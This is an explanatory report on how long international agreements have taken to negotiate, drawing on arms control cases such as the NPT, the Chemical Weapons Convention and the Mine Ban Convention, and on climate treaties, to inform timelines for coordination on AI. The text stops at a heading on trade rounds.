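# How long international agreements take to negotiate, and what that means for coordination on AI

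## How an international agreement is made and how its duration is counted

An international agreement is a set of promises between governments about what each will or will not do. Governments have used such agreements to limit weapons, cut pollution and open their markets. Some take weeks to negotiate and others take decades, and many proposals never become agreements. Since 2023, researchers have proposed a growing number of agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The leading AI systems change within months, so how long negotiations usually take has become a practical concern.

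States might coordinate on at least four matters. The first is incident reporting, in which governments would tell one another when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The second is testing, with common checks for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, before a developer takes a model further. The third is military use, where rules might reserve certain decisions for humans, above all the use of nuclear weapons. The fourth is a limit on training. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of recent proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that most rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which rules apply. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps), so the highest is ten thousand times the lowest.

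People disagree about when to start negotiating an agreement on AI. Those who favor starting early argue that treaties are slow, so governments that wait for certainty may finish too late. Those who favor waiting argue that nobody yet knows quite what to put in one. Scholefield and colleagues report that specialists generally regard the testing of AI models as an immature science, and the UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. Computation thresholds also go out of date as developers learn to do more with less computation. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted one of the proposed treaties, would have the parties review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need revising every couple of years. The weight each argument deserves depends on how long agreements take, and figures for the same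 agreement can differ by a factor of four.

### From proposal to entry into force

A treaty starts as a proposal, which may be a speech, a letter or a draft that one government puts before others. Many proposals go no further because they lack an influential sponsor. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study of how arms control treaties come about, draws on ten treaties and 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts. Bennett found that a very powerful state had backed every successful treaty on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. He also concluded that a good idea has no chance if its author introduces it in the wrong political conditions.

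In the next stage, pre-negotiation, governments sound one another out while their scientists work on definitions and on verification, the means by which states check that others keep an agreement. Bennett's interviewees said this work took years and sometimes decades. Individual states, for example, had worked on verification for the chemical weapons ban for some thirty years. Bennett chose his ten treaties partly because they were widely ratified and well followed, so they cannot show how often equally long preparation failed to produce an agreement. He mentions one such case, a proposed ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, which diplomats have discussed for decades without starting formal negotiations.

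To open formal talks, states need a mandate, which is a decision on who will negotiate, where, and about what. A state that dislikes the likely outcome can refuse to start. This is easiest under a consensus rule, where a text passes only if no participating state objects. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus and is deadlocked, and Bennett reports that governments increasingly bypass it through the United Nations General Assembly.

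Small groups, often picked by the chair, do most of the drafting, and a partisan or incompetent chair can halt it. Technical definitions, quarrels inside an alliance, or an approaching election in an important country can also halt it. Outside events sometimes end the work altogether. According to Bennett's interviewees, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

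Adoption is the step at which states agree on the text of a treaty. At an international conference, adoption requires a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. An international organisation usually adopts a treaty by resolution. A state that objects can block adoption under consensus, but under majority voting it can only stay out of the treaty. That may be worse if the treaty is pointless without that state.

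States then sign. If the treaty also requires ratification, signing does not yet bind them, but they must in good faith avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. (The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects civil nuclear sites.) Ratification is a state's consent to be bound, given under its own law. In the United States, it needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, and a full Senate calendar or an unrelated dispute with the other party can delay it.

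The last stage is entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding. The negotiators write the condition for this into the text, usually as a number of ratifications, and a demanding condition can keep a finished treaty from taking effect. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* records that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and is still not in force, because certain states must ratify it first and several of them, including China, India, Pakistan and the United States, have not. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) did enter into force, but only on 27 January 1980, more than ten years after states adopted it on 22 May 1969.

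### Treaties and lighter instruments

That convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. An agreement's status depends on whether the governments meant to create legal duties. For example, the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China is a binding treaty but the 1992 Rio Declaration is not, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection.

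Binding agreements differ in how much formal procedure they require. In the United States, the president can conclude an executive agreement without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and it still binds the country internationally. In other countries, too, government departments sign technical and administrative agreements that need no ratification. In an exchange of notes, one government sends a text and the other accepts it by repeating the text in its reply. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, governments often choose this form because it is fast, and sometimes because it avoids the need for legislative approval.

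Other instruments create few legal duties or none. A political declaration records what governments intend to do. A technical standard specifies something, such as how to run a test. Experts agree on it in a standards body, and firms follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. A communication channel, such as the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, commits each side to little more than keeping the line open.

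The lighter forms are usually quicker because they skip ratification, including the wait for other countries to ratify, and because governments argue less over wording that no court will interpret. They are also quicker partly because governments tend to use them for easy matters and treaties for hard ones, so a declaration that took six weeks is weak evidence that a treaty on the same subject was taking too long. Standards don't need ratification either, but a committee that works by consensus can spend years on the text.

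States can also agree on general aims and institutions in a framework convention, then take on specific obligations in a later treaty called a protocol. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, this method makes treaty-making simpler and faster. However, it makes duration harder to count, because the count for a protocol could start with its own negotiations or with the framework talks years earlier.

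### How long the Non-Proliferation Treaty took

The same problem affects single treaties. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a good example because its dates are well documented. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 agree not to transfer such weapons and to pursue negotiations on disarmament. All parties may share in civil nuclear technology.

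Histories usually begin on 17 October 1958, when Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, put a draft resolution before the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The draft, which Aiken (1958) issued the same day in *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken*, asked only for a commission to study the danger of more states acquiring nuclear weapons and to report the following year, but Aiken told the committee he hoped the study would lead to a permanent ban.

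Accounts differ on what happened to the draft. According to the United Nations' official procedural history in Russian, *Договор о нераспространении ядерного оружия, 1968 год* (2012), the committee adopted it on 31 October. The following May, Aiken told the Irish parliament that the committee had passed a single paragraph, by 37 votes to none with 44 abstentions. He said he had then withdrawn the resolution, partly because many governments had not had time to study it (Oireachtas, *Nuclear Disarmament*, 1959). Aiken is the better witness, since he made the decision to withdraw it.

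In November 1959 the General Assembly asked a ten-nation disarmament committee to consider the spread of nuclear weapons. The committee met from March to June 1960 but never took up the issue. On 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously approved a new Irish text, Resolution 1665, which called on states to conclude an international agreement. According to Seán Ronan, one of the Irish delegates, Ireland won unanimous support by wording the resolution to avoid the issue of sharing nuclear weapons within alliances.

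NATO was discussing a nuclear force that its members would run jointly, which Moscow regarded as a way of giving West Germany access to the bomb. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* describes the plan as the main stumbling block to the treaty for three years from 1964. The United States nevertheless submitted a draft treaty on 17 August 1965, the first to deal with non-proliferation alone, and the Soviet Union submitted its own on 24 September. The General Assembly did not call on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which had succeeded a ten-nation body, to negotiate a treaty until 19 November. The drafts therefore came before the mandate, a departure from the textbook order that is common in real negotiations.

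The United States and the Soviet Union began private talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the autumn of 1966 and tentatively agreed on its basic clauses by the end of the year. The rest took longer, as the United States spent much of 1967 reassuring its allies. The two governments tabled identical drafts on 24 August. The non-nuclear states then pressed for changes on inspections, disarmament and security guarantees, and the text that reached the First Committee on 31 May 1968 was the seventh version. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. It opened for signature on 1 July, and the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 59 other countries signed that day.

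In August Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the US Senate adjourned without voting on the treaty. In his *Message to the Senate Requesting Advice and Consent to Ratification* (1969), Nixon acknowledged that he had opposed ratification soon after the invasion, and asked the Senate to act promptly. It consented on 13 March 1969. Under Article IX, the treaty could enter into force only after the UK, the Soviet Union, the US and forty other signatories had ratified it (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). They met that condition on 5 March 1970, and the treaty entered into force that day.

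The intervals below are in completed months where the exact day is known.

| Clock starts | To signature, 1 July 1968 | To entry into force, 5 March 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Western disarmament package with a non-transfer pledge, August 1957 | almost 11 years | about 12½ years |
| Irish draft resolution, 17 October 1958 | 9 years 8 months | 11 years 4 months |
| Resolution 1665, 4 December 1961 | 6 years 6 months | 8 years 3 months |
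| First US draft treaty, 17 August 1965 | 2 years 10 months | 4 years 6 months |
| General Assembly's call to negotiate, 19 November 1965 | 2 years 7 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Private US–Soviet talks, autumn 1966 | under 2 years | about 3½ years |

The NPT took a little under three years or more than eleven, depending on how one counts. A count of twelve years has to start in August 1957, when four Western governments included a promise not to transfer nuclear weapons in a wider disarmament offer. Nixon, in *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification*, described a process that spanned three presidencies, which puts his starting point no earlier than 1961.

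Each of these figures is right for some purpose. Counting from 1965 or 1966 shows how long drafting lasts once the main powers are trying. Counting from 1958 shows how early a campaign has to begin, but historians single out that date because a treaty followed, and nobody at the time could have told the Irish draft from proposals that led nowhere. The longer count also includes much idle time, since delegates in 1962 and 1963 discussed the subject only as one part of general disarmament. The shorter count leaves out the years in which France (1960) and China (1964) became nuclear-weapon states.

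Unless the text gives other dates, negotiating time means the time from a stated starting point, either the first written proposal or the opening of formal talks, to signature. It excludes ratification, which depends more on domestic politics than on bargaining between states. The negotiating times of two agreements are comparable only if they are counted from the same kind of event. For example, the NPT's nine years and eight months from the Irish draft cannot be meaningfully compared with another treaty's two years of formal talks.

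### Participation, depth, compliance and durability

Negotiating quickly is of little use if the agreement turns out badly, and four measures help judge how it turned out. One is participation, which depends on which states are bound as well as how many. The NPT has very wide membership. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* counts 191 states that have joined, while the Arms Control Association counts 190, probably because it leaves out North Korea, whose withdrawal is legally disputed. But France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

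Depth is how much an agreement requires states to change what they would otherwise do. It is the hardest of the four to measure because it requires guessing what would have happened without the agreement. The NPT required almost no change from a country with no reactors and no enemies. It required far more from Sweden, Italy, Japan, Canada and West Germany, which were all on a secret 1963 American list of eight countries likely to be able to build nuclear weapons within ten years.

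Compliance is whether the parties do what they agreed to do. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while party to the NPT, and inspectors didn't discover it until after the 1991 Gulf War. High compliance can mislead when depth is low, because states can easily keep a promise to carry on as before. Bennett identified successful treaties by their compliance, their ratifications and the harm they had prevented. Prevented harm is closer to what people care about, but it is hard to tell whether the treaty or something else prevented it.

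Durability is how long an agreement stays in force and is observed. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which its parties were to decide on its future. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Any party may still leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal on those terms in January 2003.

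## How long arms control agreements have taken

The ten arms control agreements in the table below took between three months and almost thirteen years to negotiate, with a median of a little over two and a half years. Most of the counts run from the start of formal talks to signature. The Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention were negotiated in standing committees with wider agendas, so their counts start with the first full draft.

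| Agreement and subject | Start | Signed | In force | Negotiating states | Start to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (large warships) | 12 Nov 1921 | 6 Feb 1922 | 17 Aug 1923 | 5 | almost 3 months |
| Partial Test Ban (nuclear tests, except underground) | 31 Oct 1958 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 3 | 4 years 9 months |
| Outer Space Treaty (nuclear and similar weapons in orbit) | 16 June 1966 | 27 Jan 1967 | 10 Oct 1967 | 28 | 7 months |
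| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 July 1969 | 10 Apr 1972 | 26 Mar 1975 | about 25 | 2 years 9 months |
| SALT I (US and Soviet missiles) | 17 Nov 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 2 | 2 years 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | about 40 | almost 13 years |
| START I (US and Soviet nuclear forces) | 29 June 1982 | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 2 | 9 years 1 month |
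| Comprehensive Test Ban | January 1994 | 24 Sept 1996 | not in force | 38, later 61 | about 2 years 8 months |
| Mine Ban Convention | 3 Oct 1996 | 3 Dec 1997 | 1 Mar 1999 | 50, later nearly 90 | 1 year 2 months |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear forces) | May 2009 | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 2 | about 11 months |

Other starting points are defensible. Bennett, whose database covers seven of the ten agreements, starts the Outer Space Treaty in 1965 and gets about two years. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, he gets about eight years by starting in 1984, when the mandate first allowed work on a treaty text. Ratification then added between two months and more than four years. For START I, it took over three years because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing, and three successor states besides Russia had Soviet missiles on their territory and had to join.

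### The Partial Test Ban: five years, then twelve days

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Its negotiators settled the text in less than two weeks, after years of failing to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests.

According to a chronology in Time, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles proposed a limit on nuclear tests in November 1955, and Moscow refused. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates the official negotiations from that year, when Canada and France also took part. In June 1957 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in principle but would not say how many inspections it would allow. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban in October 1958, and stopped testing while they talked. In May 1960, when the three seemed close to agreement, the Soviet Union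 shot down an American spy plane and the talks collapsed. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that they still had no treaty when John F. Kennedy became president in 1961. His military chiefs wanted to resume testing.

The obstacle was underground testing. An explosion in the open air scatters debris that other countries can collect, but an underground one may leave outsiders only a seismic signal. American officials thought they could not distinguish a significant number of these signals from earthquakes, so they wanted a few inspections on Soviet soil each year, according to an official history released by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). The Soviet Union answered that each side's own instruments were good enough. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that by early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept at most two or three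 inspections a year, while the United States, which had once asked for twenty, wanted seven.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, ended the argument on 2 July 1963. He withdrew his offer of inspections but stopped insisting on a ban on all tests. A ban on tests in the air, in space and under water needed no inspectors. The three governments met in Moscow on 15 July, agreed on a text on 25 July and signed it on 5 August. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 12 days of negotiation before the text was agreed.

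Little in the solution was new. President Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and the United States and Britain had put forward a draft of a limited treaty in August 1962. The Soviet Union rejected both. Had it been willing to agree, the drafting could have taken two weeks in 1959 as well. It became willing less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive suggest that the United States wanted to settle because of world opinion, pressure from allies and worry about more countries getting the bomb.

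Governments reached the treaty quickly by limiting what it covered. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concluded that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race, though it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The treaty also cut radioactive fallout, which had most alarmed the public. Governments did not sign a ban on underground tests for another 33 years.

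### The Chemical Weapons Convention: building the inspections

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep stocks. When governments began discussing these stocks in the late 1960s, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, because states might accept a ban on those without inspections. The proposal led to the Biological Weapons Convention in under three years. Its parties promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, which armies had stockpiled and used on a large scale.

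Governments wanted to be able to verify that others were complying with a chemical weapons ban. This was hard because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Inspections therefore had to cover private chemical plants as well as army depots, and companies feared losing their trade secrets.

A working group in Geneva began defining the issues for a chemical weapons treaty in 1980, and full negotiations on a text started in 1984. That April, US Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft that would let a state demand an inspection of any site in another state at short notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union objected to this for three years, then accepted it in 1987. The US government then had to consider the implications of foreign inspectors visiting its own secret sites, and by 1991 it was asking for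 weaker terms. In the final text, a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, but it may shield equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspections that can begin within 12 hours of notice.

The negotiators needed 26 sessions between 1984 and 1992, by Bennett's count. The resulting treaty has long annexes on verification and on confidentiality.

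Verification was only one cause of the delay. For most of the 1980s both superpowers still wanted chemical weapons, and the United States began making new ones in 1987. Negotiators resolved the last major disputes in 1991 and 1992, after the Cold War had ended. In May 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would give up its entire stock. If both governments had wanted to give up the weapons in 1984, they would probably have agreed on inspection rules sooner. But they probably could not have finished within two years of changing their minds without the technical work of the 1980s. Bennett's interviewees called the convention's existence a miracle, because it required intrusive inspections and covered materials that civilian industry also uses.

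The long negotiation gave the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has overseen the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. The convention did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after joining. But compliance was worse under the Biological Weapons Convention, which was negotiated more quickly. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it was a party. Wasil and colleagues note that the convention had no means of detecting the programme, which defectors exposed. Governments later tried to add inspections to that convention and failed, partly because the United States feared that inspections would expose commercial secrets.

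### The Mine Ban Convention: leaving the consensus forum

States first addressed landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention with separate protocols for particular weapons. A review conference that ended in May 1996 tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them, because the parties decide by consensus and several military powers would not agree.

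Canada then invited governments that favored a ban to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, and fifty attended as full participants. On the last day, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most of his guests by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been negotiated. Austria supplied a draft. Bennett lists four main conferences, three of which lasted three or four days. The last was an eighteen-day meeting in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, so no single government could block it. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea and more time to comply, and did not sign after the other governments refused.

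A coalition of charities had campaigned for a ban since 1992, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had supported it, so the arguments had been made many times before the fourteen months began. But the method worked again when Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones. That process produced a treaty text in Dublin in May 2008, after little more than a year.

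Governments that leave a consensus forum to negotiate elsewhere give up broad participation. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have all stayed out of the Mine Ban Convention. Bennett still credits it with almost ending the international trade in landmines, although some countries make their own. That is probably too much credit, since the United States had suspended its exports in 1992, but the convention did make the trade disreputable for others. The same approach has achieved far less with nuclear weapons. In 2017 a majority of the world's governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in about four months. No state with nuclear weapons has joined, so the treaty removes no warheads, whereas a mine ban protects civilians in every country that adopts it, even if others stay out.

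### The Outer Space Treaty: a ban before deployment

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft on 16 June 1966. The General Assembly endorsed a common text on 19 December, and states signed it in January 1967.

The idea was almost ten years old by then. Bennett traces it to a Soviet-led proposal of 1957, and in 1963 the General Assembly, with the support of both superpowers, had asked all states to keep such weapons out of orbit. The treaty gave legal force to a promise the superpowers had already made. It also covered a class of weapon that no state had deployed, so there was nothing to dismantle and there were no stocks to count or bases to inspect.

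The treaty was negotiated quickly largely because little was at stake. A warhead in orbit is expensive and hard to maintain, and it passes over its target only at certain times, so missiles on land or in submarines were better weapons. The treaty did not restrict those missiles, even though they fly through space, or the military satellites that both countries valued. Bennett thinks it can't be proven that the treaty prevented any harm, since countries might never have put weapons in orbit even without it.

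But something was still at stake, because in 1966 the Soviet Union was testing a missile that would carry a warhead part of the way around the Earth in orbit before dropping it on a target. The United States later decided that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead never completed a full orbit. If either country had deployed permanent orbital weapons before the treaty, it would have had crews, contractors and war plans to protect, and the other would have wanted to catch up before agreeing to stop. Negotiating early therefore helped to keep the stakes low, but it does not guarantee success. A decade later, the superpowers failed to ban anti-satellite weapons even though few existed.

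### Talks that have not produced a treaty

Every agreement in the table was signed, so the table understates how long a negotiation can last. Including the proposed ban on making fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon, would raise the average considerably. The General Assembly called for such a treaty in December 1993, and in March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on terms for negotiating it. More than 31 years later, governments have not begun negotiating the text.

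Verification would be very expensive, but Bennett considers the rivalry between India and Pakistan a bigger obstacle, as each thought a ban would favor the other. The 1995 terms left open whether the treaty would cover existing material, and Pakistan fears that a ban on future production alone would lock in an Indian advantage. In 2009 the conference adopted a programme of work that included the talks, but Pakistan then used the consensus rule to stop them from starting. Other governments could negotiate elsewhere, as they did on landmines, but a treaty without the countries still making weapons material would accomplish little.

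A more recent example is the discussions on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The CCW's parties first met to discuss them in Geneva in May 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. By May 2023, nine years after the first meeting, the group had produced only an outline of non-binding prohibitions and limits, as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) noted. Later that year the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for specific bans and restrictions by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026 and warned that the risks had grown, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. They called the CCW's review conference that November the "clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

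In October seven countries from different regions proposed 25 days of negotiations on AI weapons in 2027, with a draft protocol that year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant CCW committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft by the end of that period. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reports that 163 countries had just voted for a resolution on the issue.

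The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how that majority gave way in the closing days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put alternatives beside all the proposal's main terms, such as "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which few delegates could explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions, but no longer that it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the remaining strong words, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

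On 21 November 2026, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. The parties put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the group has finished drafting, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss news agency's report in Blick, *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026), likewise says a legally binding agreement remains out of reach for now.

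The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who plainly wants a treaty, thinks the decision gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules in the CCW. He is right about the veto, but both countries already had it. The new mandate commits the parties to work on a text, which is more than they had agreed to in 2014. But even if the group finishes on time, the process will have lasted more than fourteen years without yet producing a signed agreement.

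The substantive dispute is over whether new law is needed. Russia holds that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Campaigners cited by Jurist count 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Those states could take the issue to another forum, as Canada did with mines, and Løvold thinks they will have to. Russia and the United States would probably not take part.

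### What separates the quick cases from the slow

A large number of parties slows negotiations mainly when each one can block the text. Nearly ninety governments finished the Mine Ban Treaty in fourteen months, while two took nine years over START I. In August 1996, India blocked the finished text of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it three weeks later by 158 votes to 3. The treaty still cannot enter into force unless India ratifies it.

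Inspections have a clearer effect on how long talks take. The two slowest agreements in the table, the Chemical Weapons Convention and START I, also had the most intrusive inspections. START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and allowed short-notice visits and permanent inspectors outside certain factories to check compliance. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the nine years of START I talks as intermittent, and the Soviet Union refused to negotiate for over a year from late 1983.

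Verification is much less of an obstacle when states can do it from outside or already know how to do it. Battleships are hard to hide, so the Washington Naval Treaty could list by name the ships each country would scrap. SALT I relied on satellites, which could count missile launchers, but this left the number of warheads on each missile unlimited. New START took under a year because negotiators could adapt START I's inspections, and they dropped the permanent monitors. Scientists had worked on detecting nuclear tests for decades before formal talks on the Comprehensive Test Ban began. Bennett concludes that verification makes an agreement harder to finish but more effective if finished, and the contrast between the chemical and biological weapons conventions supports this.

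States also move faster when they don't much value the weapon. Bennett found that all ten treaties he studied controlled weapons or activities of limited military use compared with the alternatives. His finding is partly circular, since a weapon looks less useful once governments have given it up. The Washington Naval Treaty also fits the finding badly, because battleships were the most prized weapons of their day. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on them within three months because a building race would have been ruinously expensive, and each kept a large fleet. Governments can therefore limit a valued weapon quickly if they mainly want to stop their rivals from building more. Giving one up entirely has taken longer, as with chemical weapons, or has not happened, as with nuclear weapons.

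Ten cases are too few to separate these influences, particularly as they tend to occur together. Governments demand both the strictest inspections and a veto when an agreement covers the weapons they most fear losing.

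## How long climate and trade agreements have taken

Climate and trade agreements involve nearly every government, and a small group of objectors can usually block an agreement, whereas a few powerful states could settle most arms control agreements among themselves. Even so, the three main climate treaties took about as long to negotiate as a typical arms control treaty. Rounds of global trade talks have lengthened from a few months in the 1940s to more than seven years for the last completed round.

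### Three climate treaties and a failed round

Each count in this table starts with the negotiating mandate.

| Agreement | Mandate | Adopted | Opened for signature | In force | Mandate to signature | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | 21 Dec 1990 | 9 May 1992 | 4 June 1992 | 21 Mar 1994 | 1 year 5 months | 1 year 9 months |
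| Kyoto Protocol | 7 Apr 1995 | 11 Dec 1997 | 16 Mar 1998 | 16 Feb 2005 | 2 years 11 months | 6 years 11 months |
| Copenhagen round | 15 Dec 2007 | no treaty by 19 Dec 2009 | – | – | – | – |
| Paris Agreement | 11 Dec 2011 | 12 Dec 2015 | 22 Apr 2016 | 4 Nov 2016 | 4 years 4 months | 6 months |

Governments drafted the Framework Convention quickly, partly because they wanted it ready for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 and partly because it required little of them. It commits them to the general aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. The United States refused a binding limit on emissions, so industrialized countries accepted only a loosely worded goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

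The convention mainly set up a process for further negotiation. It created a yearly conference of the parties, a secretariat and a scientific advisory body, and it required governments to report their emissions. When the conference first met, in Berlin in 1995, the parties decided that the existing commitments were inadequate and gave negotiators until 1997 to write a protocol with numerical limits. Each state could then decide whether to join the protocol, and a state that declined stayed in the convention and kept its seat at the yearly conference. Governments had used the same sequence for the ozone layer, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later.

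This method lets governments start before they agree on numbers, and their emissions reports give later negotiators data. But early choices are hard to undo. The convention's annexes separated industrialized countries from all others, and the Berlin mandate ruled out new commitments for the others, including China. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any protocol on those terms. The parties also failed to agree on a voting rule at their first conference, and have decided by consensus ever since.

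The Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. It could take effect only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 percent, so after President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in November 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO).

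The limits began to apply in January 2008, almost thirteen years after the Berlin mandate. The countries that stayed in the protocol met their targets as a group, but it is hard to tell how much the protocol contributed. Emissions in Russia and much of eastern Europe had already fallen far below 1990 levels because industry there had collapsed, and the financial crisis of 2008 helped other countries meet their targets. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. In December 2012, governments adopted a second set of Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020. They ratified it so slowly that it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day the targets expired.

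At Bali in December 2007, governments gave themselves two years to agree on a treaty that covered all the large emitters. More than a hundred heads of state and government came to Copenhagen in December 2009 to meet that deadline. They disagreed over whether China and other large developing countries should accept commitments, and over how far outsiders could check compliance. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out a short political accord. Bolivia, Sudan, Venezuela and a few others objected, partly because a small group had written it, so the conference could only "take note" of it.

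### How Paris gained speed and gave up depth

The Copenhagen accord invited countries to submit targets of their own choosing, and the Paris Agreement made this a general rule. Each party must submit a target, report on its progress, and submit a new target every five years, but it is not obliged to meet its target. Most governments had announced their targets before the Paris conference opened, so delegates did not have to bargain over them there.

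Letting countries choose their own targets also made the agreement easier to join. Since it contained no new binding limits on emissions, President Obama could accept it as an executive agreement, without a vote in the Senate. On the final day of talks, American officials noticed that one clause said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, and delegates changed the word to "should" so that the agreement would not need a Senate vote. As with Kyoto, entry into force required 55 parties that produced 55 percent of emissions, but this time the share was of the whole world's emissions. Governments met this condition less than six months after the signing ceremony, and some hurried because of the American election that November.

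The Paris talks alone took four years and four months by a fair count, but they resumed work that had failed at Copenhagen. The whole process took more than eight years, counted from the Bali mandate.

Paris gave up depth for wide participation, since a government can pledge to do what it would have done anyway. The first targets together fell far short of the treaty's aim of holding warming well below 2°C. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) cites the political scientist Michael Gilligan's argument that a large membership need not make an agreement shallow if members can set their policies at different levels, because a reluctant state then doesn't weaken everyone else's obligations. This holds for Paris in that no reluctant government could stop Europe from pledging more, but the agreement gave Europe no legal assurance that others would pledge more in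 return.

The effect of Paris is even harder to measure than Kyoto's. Estimates of warming under current policies have fallen since 2015 but remain well above 2°C. The prices of solar power, wind power and batteries also fell steeply in those years, for reasons that long predate the agreement. The United States joined the agreement by a president's decision and has left it the same way twice, in November 2020 and January 2026.

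### The trade rounds

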